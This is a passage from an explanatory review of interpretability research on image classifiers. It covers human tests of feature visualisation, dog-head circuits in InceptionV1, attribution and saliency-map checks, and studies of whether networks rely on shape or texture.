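*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such test on neurons inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. These images were either photographs or synthesised using the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants then picked which of two new photographs strongly activated the neuron, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

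In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster, and more confident, with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, these figures fell to about 64% and 73%.

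Neither lack of expertise nor the choice of neurons explained the gap. Experts did no better than people without experience of such networks, and neurons hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

Participants had to judge photographs, which may have given reference photographs an unfair advantage over synthesised images. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict how a neuron responds to natural images. Their test is a reasonable measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show whether participants had identified the cause of the activation. If all nine reference photographs showed a cat on a sofa, a participant could correctly choose another cat on a sofa without knowing whether the neuron responded to fur or upholstery.

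In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell what activates a neuron. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a neuron detects ears should choose the copy with the ears uncovered.

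Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised | 67% (68% in the paper's summary) |
| Photographs, blurred photographs with one sharp patch, or a mixture of photographs and synthesised images | 66–67% |

Synthesised images helped, but no more than photographs did, and combining the two didn't help further. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants. Simple rules that ignored the neuron did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object scored 63%, as did choosing the copy in which it covered the less varied patch.

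The result is evidence against the claim that synthesised images are especially good at revealing causes, but the test was coarse. A square of that size covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224-pixel picture and can hide a cat's eye, nose and whiskers together, so knowing exactly which of them the neuron detects would often not help.

### Larger and newer networks

Researchers developed most visualisation methods on InceptionV1, which is small by current standards. Larger networks might be easier to interpret if they have enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original prediction task on nine classifiers, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a version of the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million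 images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons.

None of the other networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs, participants scored around 80% for all of them, and somewhat lower for the ConvNeXt and vision transformers than for InceptionV1. Participants scored higher with photographs than with synthesised images for every network. Synthesised images from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but still much less helpful than photographs.

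All these scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the neuron most and least. The researchers also tried less extreme photographs on two networks. At the 99th percentile of activation, which is still very high, scores with photographs dropped sharply and scores with synthesised images fell close to chance. People who have seen the images that activate a neuron most can therefore recognise other extreme cases, but they know little about how it responds to a typical picture. This limit matters for explaining how a network classifies an ordinary photograph of a cat, which will activate most of the relevant neurons only moderately.

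Human tests are also expensive, at about $25,000 to cover the roughly 7,000 neurons of InceptionV1. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a program that picks whichever new photograph looks more like the reference images. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, but less well in later ones, where one would expect to find animal detectors. The researchers used photographs as references because synthesised images had consistently scored lower in human tests.

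### A network built to deceive

The human tests measure how much people learn from visualisations that have not been manipulated. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a visualisation can also be entirely misleading. They altered InceptionV1 so that a neuron responded to one thing in photographs while its synthesised image showed another.

Their method relies on the fact that synthesised images, from the first noise to the final result, look quite unlike photographs. They trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. Suppose F is a neuron that detects feathers and D one that detects doughnuts. With a large constant k, the circuit works roughly as follows:

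B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

Let k be 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8 and D = 1, E is 1, so B is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0, C is 8 and the new neuron A outputs 8. During feature visualisation E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a doughnut, although in photographs A responds only to feathers. Changing every neuron in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

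Another alteration, which needed no extra classifier, added neurons that stay inactive for photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that gradient ascent reaches. Gradient ascent then produced nearly the same image for all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Someone has to build such circuits into a classifier deliberately, so the researchers also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised images for its output classes and compared the activations these caused in each earlier layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. Synthesised images scored close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only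 in the last third. In those first two thirds, an image synthesised for a cat class thus caused activations about as similar to those from cat photographs as a picture of an aeroplane would.

Some difference in early layers would be harmless, since a synthesised cat needn't have the same edges and colours as a real one. But the mismatch extended into layers that respond to more complex patterns. This is a serious problem for using an image synthesised for a class to trace how the network recognises a real cat. The check covered only images for output classes, so it doesn't measure how well images for neurons in the middle of the network represent normal processing.

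### How much a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the method can come with a general guarantee. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a researcher has found both the image that gives 10 and the image that gives 0. Guessing 5 for any other image is never wrong by more than 5. No rule for predicting activations from the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher knows that the function is a neural network. For any such network, there is another with the same two extreme images for which the rule is off by at least 5 on some image. It is also impossible to guarantee that a rule will correctly tell whether an activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, for example that activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

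This worst-case result allows for networks whose extreme images are useless as a guide, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks. The participants who scored 82% were learning something from synthesised images. Without assumptions about the network, a handful of photographs couldn't guarantee correct predictions for new photographs either.

Geirhos and colleagues disagree with *Feature Visualization* less than their title, *Don't trust your eyes*, suggests. *Feature Visualization* had already warned that the method alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploring what a neuron might detect, but not for confirming it. For unit 143, the synthesised images suggested fur, and the photographs provided a separate check.

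### Later methods

Defenders have also argued that the human tests measured the weakness of an early method. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that on a vision transformer the 2017 method produced images with far more fine ripple than photographs have. Their own method, MACO, prevents this. Each wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases:

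image = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ adjusted to maximise the objective

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The choice makes sense because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

In a covered-square test with 174 participants, people who saw MACO's images chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw images from the 2017 method. Results with the 2017 method's images did not differ significantly from results with no images. The test used output neurons from three networks, and the vision transformer's were the hardest to predict. No group saw photographs, so the test doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap between synthesised images and photographs that Borowski and colleagues found.

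Fel and colleagues also found that removing random cropping and noise from MACO made the images less natural but raised the average logit from about 5 to nearly 12. They acknowledge that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that it may take an image unlike any photograph to show that a network relies on an odd feature. If a classifier relied on unusually fine patterns in fur, MACO's fixed magnitudes could hide them.

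*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a comparison to real photographs. The program records how each neuron's activations are distributed over a set of reference photographs, then adjusts the synthesised image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages images that repeat the same eye or snout everywhere, because photographs rarely produce so many high activations. For neurons inside the network, the program also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron under study. Otherwise, grass behind an animal could appear in the image of an ear detector because grass and ears often occur together.

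VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text, identified the intended class of 67% of VITAL's images for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images as better matches for class names and for photographs that activated a neuron, and their descriptions of these images came closer to the correct class.

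Recognisability is a weaker test than predicting activations, though, and VITAL has a built-in advantage on it. The program steers each image towards the typical contents of reference photographs from the same class, whether or not the network uses those contents. If most photographs of Persian cats include a cushion, the synthesised image may include one too. Researchers originally synthesised images to separate the features that cause a network's response from those that only correlate with it, and VITAL loses some of that separation.

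The relevance estimates partly solve this problem. Görgün and colleagues used them to find the neurons in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer that mattered most to its dog classes. Some of these neurons appeared to detect legs, ears and fur of a particular colour. Görgün and colleagues suggest that the network needs specific fur colours to tell ImageNet's many dog breeds apart.

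## How do edges and fur become an animal's head?

A synthesised image can suggest that a neuron detects an ear or a patch of fur, but it doesn't show how the network detects them. To find out, researchers study the weights that connect neurons in one layer to those in the next. They call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. The most closely studied circuits are in InceptionV1, and the best-known one for an animal's head detects dogs.

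### From edges to eyes and fur

InceptionV1 starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine "mixed" layers that each combine windows of several sizes. Researchers have sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families of similar detectors. Some families are grouped only for convenience, but the overall progression across the layers is clear.

| Layer | What many of its neurons detect |
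|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges at a particular angle, contrasts between two colours |
| conv2d1 | Edges at a particular angle, whichever side is darker |
| conv2d2 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | Longer curves, triangles, small circles, eyes, early signs of fur |
| mixed3b | Outlines of objects, fur that parts in a particular direction, eyes, crude and very small heads |
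| mixed4a and later | Parts of animals such as snouts, then whole heads |

The edge neuron described earlier, with weights of −1, 0 and 1, had an activation of 180 where dark fur met a white wall on its right, and 0 on the cat's other side. The first layer, conv2d0, usually also contains the opposite neuron, with weights of 1, 0 and −1, which gives 0 on the first side and 180 on the second. A neuron in the next layer, conv2d1, that adds these two activations gives 180 on both sides. It therefore detects the cat's outline whether the fur is darker or lighter than what is next to it.

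Later steps also depend on where the earlier detectors are active. In mixed3a, the neurons for small circles and eyes combine tiny curves from conv2d2. A circle detector responds to an arch at the top of its window, a bowl at the bottom and a sideways curve on each side. In a made-up example, each curve has an activation of 1 and a weight of 1 when it is in the right place, and the constant is −2. The complete rim of a cat's eye then gives 4 − 2 = 2, three of the curves give 1, and two give 0. The same four curves in the wrong places also give 0, because their weights there are zero and the negative total is set to 0.

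Olah and colleagues show this kind of arrangement in the real weights between early and later curve detectors. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one. If both detect curves at the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron adds up short pieces of curve at successive points. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at these points. The published grids are slightly simplified, because each is the product of two successive sets of weights and ignores the ReLU between them.

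Fur detection follows a similar pattern. Neurons in mixed3a respond to early signs of fur, and neurons in mixed3b combine these to detect strands that converge in a particular way, like hair parting on a head. These oriented fur detectors probably exist because ImageNet contains many dogs.

Deeper layers are less well understood. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that he and his colleagues understood about 80% of the early layers, but only about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. Many neurons in mixed3b seem to be partway towards detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders on these first five layers and found that at least some seemingly uninterpretable neurons contribute to interpretable features.

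### How left and right profiles become one head

Olah and colleagues traced a circuit across four layers of InceptionV1 that detects left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads separately, then combines them. A network that can already detect eyes, fur and snouts could detect a head more simply, by adding up the evidence for them wherever they appear in the image.

The circuit has two mirrored pathways. At each stage, one pathway detects the left-facing version of a feature and the other detects the right-facing version. Each pathway also has negative weights into the other, so strong evidence for a left-facing head reduces the response of the right-facing detectors. After three layers, neurons with positive weights from both pathways respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this step "unioning over cases".

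Invented numbers show what the mutual inhibition adds. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = ReLU(L − R)

right = ReLU(R − L)

head = left + right

A clear left profile with L = 5 and R = 1 gives 4 + 0 = 4, and its mirror image gives 0 + 4 = 4. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might support both directions equally, with L = R = 3, which gives 0. A neuron that added L and R would give 6 in all three cases, so its output wouldn't distinguish a head from the jumble.

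The position of the parts matters too. One pair of neurons in the circuit detects a head with a neck, and the weights from the head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. In the detector that combines the two kinds of head, the areas of positive weight extend from the centre in a different direction for each kind, so both snouts end at the same point. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the weights into this combined detector are approximately mirror images of each other. It also reports mirrored pairs of snout detectors, and long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog-head feature.

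This is good evidence that InceptionV1 can represent the arrangement of a head. It doesn't show that every dog's score depends on that arrangement, because eyes, fur and snouts also affect the later head detectors by more direct routes. These routes may be necessary because, in the invented example, a dog facing the camera could support both directions equally and score 0, like the jumble.

Deleting part of the circuit tests whether the network uses it. Olah reports that removing the right-facing detector for a head with a neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is the error we would expect from the circuit, and it links the detector to the network's answers. But the claim comes from a talk, so it is weaker evidence than the deletion experiments that measured accuracy for each class.

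Networks other than InceptionV1 also combine mirrored views. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* describes object-recognition networks whose late layers respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face. But this similarity doesn't establish that those networks also have two competing pathways.

### Why the circuit is for dogs

ImageNet has far more classes for dogs than for domestic cats, and a classifier must identify the same breed whichever way the animal's head faces. Detectors for snouts, floppy ears and fur help with many dog classes at once, so training has far more opportunity to refine them than to refine a detector used only for Siamese cats.

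No one appears to have published an equally detailed tracing of a cat's head, though one may exist. Likely components include unit 372, which appears to detect whiskers, and the eye detectors in mixed3a and mixed3b, which could serve cats as well as dogs. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) estimated which parts of a photograph of a tabby affected different neurons in GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. In a middle layer, one neuron depended mostly on animals' eyes and another mainly on the background. The study didn't trace how these neurons combine to detect a cat's head.

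The network might use much of its dog circuit for cats, since both animals have two eyes, fur and a nose, arranged similarly. But cats have shorter muzzles and ears that usually stand up, and the network has to use some difference to tell the classes apart. The dog circuit therefore shows how such a network can combine simpler features to detect a head, but not which parts of this method it uses for cats.

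### Seven tests, and how many the head detectors have passed

The seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for curve detectors can also serve as tests of whether a neuron detects a head.

| Test | Result for curve detectors | Use on dog-head detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Synthesised images show curves | Done |
| Dataset examples | Photographs with the strongest activations contain curves at the expected angle | Done |
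| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners don't do so strongly | Proposed, using a 3D model of a dog's head |
| Joint tuning | As a picture rotates, one neuron falls silent and the next becomes active | No result reported |
| Implementation | The weights from earlier layers form a method for detecting curves | Done in outline |
| Use | Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected | Done in part, by following left and right heads into the combined detector |
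| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand produce similar detectors | No result reported |

The first two tests already rule out some wrong interpretations of a neuron. Olah uses neuron 409 in layer mixed4b as an example. Photographs that activate it show dogs' heads, but the neuron might detect only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Its synthesised image shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged together, which fits a head detector better than either alternative.

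To check whether unit 379 in mixed3b detects curves, a researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. Patches with complete or imperfect curves accounted for an estimated 55% of the unit's total activation. Some of the remaining activation came from faint curves that the researcher had missed, and some may have been noise. On drawn curves, the activation was as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs.

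The seventh and most demanding test is to write the weights of an artificial network based on an understanding of the real one. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, and their curve neurons responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of angles and sizes. The reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, but none for animal heads. A similar reconstruction of a cat-head circuit would have to include eyes, fur and their permitted positions, so success would be strong evidence that researchers understood the circuit.

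### Crediting a class score to features

Reading weights works best between neighbouring layers. A floppy-ear detector in the middle of InceptionV1 affects "Labrador retriever" through many later neurons, and its effect varies with the photograph. Attribution estimates the whole effect in one step. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, multiply a neuron's activation by a gradient:

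attribution(i, c) = aᵢ · ∂logit(c)/∂aᵢ

The gradient is the rate at which the logit for class c rises as the activation aᵢ rises. The following numbers are invented:

| Feature | Activation | Gradient for Labrador | Gradient for tiger cat | Attribution to Labrador | Attribution to tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Whiskers | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
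| Grass | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The floppy ear favours Labrador over tiger cat by 2.8, and the whiskers favour tiger cat by 1.8. Grass has the highest activation but doesn't affect the choice, because it raises both logits equally.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies this calculation to a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. It represents each neuron in layer mixed4d by its synthesised image and compares the neurons' attributions to "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Both classes are evaluated on the same photograph, so the activations are the same and only the gradients differ. In a blog post with the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe how detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". The neurons credited to "tiger cat" appear only as images, so calling one of them a stripe or whisker detector would be an interpretation.

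Detectors described by the same words can also differ. GoogLeNet has several neurons for floppy ears, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, amounts of droop and surroundings. Each neuron also has an activation at every position, so adding up the attributions over positions shows which detector mattered but not where. Adding them up over neurons instead shows only the positions that mattered.

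In the last layer, the logit is a weighted sum, so deleting a neuron lowers it by exactly the neuron's activation times its gradient. In earlier layers, this product only approximates the effect of deletion. Suppose two whisker detectors both have an activation of 1, and a later neuron adds them but can't exceed 1. A small change to either detector leaves the later neuron at 1, so both gradients and both attributions are zero. But deleting both detectors would reduce the later neuron to 0.

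Other ways of dividing the credit have a related problem. If the left whiskers appear first, they raise the later neuron from 0 to 1 and get all the credit, because the right whiskers then add nothing. The reverse happens if the right whiskers appear first. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call path dependence. They consider attribution reliable between adjacent layers, and in their experience it is more consistent for high-level features near the output than for pixels. They don't offer a measurement showing that the floppy-ear result is free of the problem.

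### What sanity checks reveal about saliency maps

The most familiar form of attribution is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels or regions that contributed most to the classifier's score for a class. Even a convincing map that highlights a cat's face doesn't prove that the classifier used the face, because a program that only traced the edges in the photograph could highlight it too.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and computed the maps again. Another trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map explains how a network recognises cats, it should change when the network loses that ability.

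Maps made from plain gradients passed these checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the layers, largely failed, and its maps still looked convincing after the upper layers were randomised. In maps that multiply each pixel by its gradient, the object's outline could survive even when the gradients were random, because the pixel values dominated the product.

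Activation times gradient has the same form, so the same doubt applies to it. If one neuron has an activation of 20 and another has an activation of 1, random gradients of ±0.1 would give attributions of ±2 and ±0.1. The first neuron would look more important only because it was more active. Adebayo and colleagues tested maps over pixels, not lists of hidden neurons, so their results don't refute the comparison between Labrador and tiger cat. But a similar test could be run here by randomising the layers above mixed4d and seeing whether floppy ears still favour Labrador.

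Changing the photograph gives more direct evidence. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability the network assigned to "pomeranian". The network therefore relied on something in that region, but the test doesn't show whether it was the eyes, the snout or their arrangement.

### Circuits in newer networks

Most of the evidence on circuits comes from one convolutional network, InceptionV1. Longon (2025) writes in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* that researchers have limited knowledge of how InceptionV1 copes with changes such as rotation and size, and that other architectures are largely unexplored. Longon found that many neurons in the middle of a ResNet-18 respond similarly to an object at different sizes, which would help a network recognise a cat both in close-up and across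 the room.

In vision transformers, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every patch, called the residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the stream into features at every layer of three transformers, and people labelled about 6,600 of them. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and other local patterns, while features for objects and their parts became more common in later layers. One feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of various different-looking animals.

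To connect the features, the method starts with those that most affect the chosen class and works backwards. At each layer, it keeps the features with the largest estimated effect on the ones already selected. It again estimates the effect by multiplying a gradient by an activation, but first subtracts the feature's median activation. One circuit combines colour contrasts into lines and lines into curves, much as InceptionV1 does. Another leads from green and round shapes to "Granny Smith" apples.

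The researchers tested these circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs by replacing features with their median activations. In the transformer trained on class labels, the selected features recovered 94.1% of the target class's score, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly selected features. The evidence for individual connections was weaker. Removing a circuit's features at one layer reduced the activation of its later features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The method also averages each feature over all patches, so the circuit doesn't show where a snout must lie relative to the eyes, which is the spatial detail that made the dog-head circuit informative.

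Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, traced connections between larger components instead. These were attention heads, which mix information from different patches, and MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. The classes they studied included "tabby cat". Their automatic procedure works as follows:

1. Take a photograph of a tabby, and make a copy in which another program has removed the cat and filled the gap with plausible background.
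2. Run both through the network and record what every component sends to later components.
3. Replace the signal along one connection with the signal from the copy without the cat.
4. If the class score hardly changes, leave that connection out of the circuit. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat for the other connections.

The background is the same in both pictures, so the procedure favours connections that carry information about the animal rather than the sofa. In a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified photographs of their target classes almost perfectly. But this measure includes only photographs of the target class, so a circuit that labelled every photograph "tabby cat" would also score 100% on tabbies.

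Circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more connections with each other than with those for a revolver or a fish, which suggests that the network uses some of the same pathways to recognise related animals. But repeated searches for the same class found different circuits. The connections shared by two such circuits made up about 60% to 80% of all the connections in either. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that the network has several partly overlapping ways to reach the same answer.

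The connections in the tabby circuit are sufficient for the class, but the circuit doesn't show whether they carry information about ears, stripes or whiskers. Żukowska and colleagues propose combining their method with an analysis of the neurons inside each component, which could show what information the connections carry.

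## Do classifiers go by a cat's fur or by its shape?

InceptionV1 can detect both fur and how the parts of a head are arranged. An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both, so a correct answer doesn't show which the classifier used. Researchers have tried to separate the two cues by combining the shape of one animal with the surface of another, and by removing a single cue from a photograph. The results at first seem contradictory.

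### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave three pictures to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network classified a close-up of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 81.4%, and a photograph of a cat as "tabby" with 71.1%. The third picture had the cat's shape and the elephant skin's texture. People still see a cat in it, but the network classified it as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. The next most probable classes were indri (a lemur) and black swan.

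Style transfer can produce a cue-conflict image, such as one with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. A program runs a cat photograph through a trained network and records which neurons are active at which positions. It also runs a picture of elephant skin through the network, but keeps only the Gram matrices of the activations, which capture texture but not layout. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble the cat's and its Gram matrices resemble the elephant skin's.

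Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these hybrids from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 textures. They used 16 categories, including cat, dog, elephant, bottle and clock, and kept only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. From the answers they computed each network's shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

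Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape's category nor the texture's. Suppose a network classifies 75 hybrids with a cat's shape. It labels 10 as cats, 30 as the category that supplied the texture, and 35 as something else. Its shape bias is 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%, although it labelled only 13% of the pictures as cats.

| Who classified the hybrids | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
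| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16, another convolutional classifier | 17.2% |

The study's 97 people and 48,560 trials were spread over nine experiments. The 95.9% comes from ten people, who each saw every hybrid for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers told another ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias.

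The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. This result is hard to interpret, since a network trained on photographs may fail on line drawings only because it was not trained on any. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used hybrids, which look more like photographs.

### What the training pictures reward

The preference for texture might have come from the design of convolutional networks or from the photographs used to train them. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of about 79,000. A tabby might then have the brushstrokes of a seascape. Its texture would no longer predict its label, but its outline would mostly remain.

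A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The architecture can therefore learn to go by shape. But the network trained on stylised pictures classified only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the one trained on ordinary photographs. A network trained on both sets together and then on the ordinary one alone classified 76.7% correctly.

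In 2020, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also traced the bias mainly to training. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* summarises their finding that the training objective and changes made to the training photographs, such as blurring, affected shape bias more than the architecture did.

### Classifiers that see only small patches

Training does little to make a network learn shape if small patches of a photograph are enough to identify its class. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge tested how well images can be classified from patches alone, using BagNets, which are modified ResNet-50s whose neurons each respond to only a small square of the image, even in the last layer. A BagNet adds up the evidence from all the squares, so it can't detect whether the ears are above the eyes unless both fit into one square.

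The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The figures come from Geirhos and colleagues, who also trained and tested the BagNets on stylised pictures.

| Network | Largest square a neuron sees | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
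| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Squares nine pixels wide, which might show a few tufts of fur, are enough for a classifier to reach 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs. They are nearly useless on stylised ones, so the painted styles did remove most of the local evidence. Results from larger squares are harder to interpret, because a square 33 pixels wide can contain a cat's whole eye or the tip of an ear, which are small shapes rather than textures.

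BagNets show that a classifier could do well on ImageNet without looking at a whole animal, but not that an ordinary ResNet-50 works this way. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained separate networks on pictures reduced to shape, texture or colour. On 12 ImageNet classes that seemed to depend on shape, the shape network reached 90% accuracy and the texture network 84%. On 14 classes that seemed to depend on texture, the shape network reached 64% and the texture network 81%. Shape or texture alone was often enough to identify the class, so a classifier trained on whole photographs could use either.

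### Faults in the hybrid pictures

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* argues that the cue-conflict test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape, for reasons unrelated to how either normally recognises objects.

One fault is that the textures also include shapes and colours. A bottle has no surface pattern of its own, so the "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. A network that outputs "bottle" may have recognised the outline of a small bottle.

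Style transfer also covers the background with the new texture. If a cat fills a third of the picture, the elephant skin still covers all of it. Convolutional classifiers such as InceptionV1 average their final feature maps over all positions, so the elephant gets more evidence simply because its texture covers more area.

The third fault is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. Someone unsure what to choose may have looked for the icon whose outline matched the picture.

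In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether the hybrids show each cue clearly by asking 22 people to name the shape category and the texture category in each picture. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%, so people's high shape bias may be partly due to textures they couldn't make out.

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet did worse still. When they could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape category for 4% of the hybrids on average and the texture category for 21%. The standard test considers only its own 16 categories, which raises these figures to 20% and 30%. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat", because "rabbit" isn't one of the 16.

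Shape bias is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right. A network's shape bias can also rise just because it gets worse at textures, without it getting better at shapes.

Kim and colleagues therefore built a test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside an object. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. For a standard ResNet-50, the texture score made up almost half (0.49) of the combined score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the hybrids.

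This doesn't settle which cue classifiers use for cats. The shape pictures come from classes with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the texture pictures from classes with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The score compares how well a network recognises some classes by outline with how well it recognises others by surface, so it can't show which cue the network would use for an animal that has both. When the researchers tried less distinctive classes, the test no longer gave clear results.

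### Taking one cue away

Instead of setting cues against each other, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* removes them one at a time and measures how much accuracy is left. The researchers took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of the same 16 categories and altered every photograph in four ways:

- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges.
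- To suppress global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to grey.

In a picture 224 pixels wide, the tiles of the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide. Shuffling them might separate a cat's eye from its nose or cut an ear in half, but it leaves most small patches of fur intact.

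Twenty people classified the same pictures, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each network and the group of people kept after each change.

| | No texture | No global shape | No local shape | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
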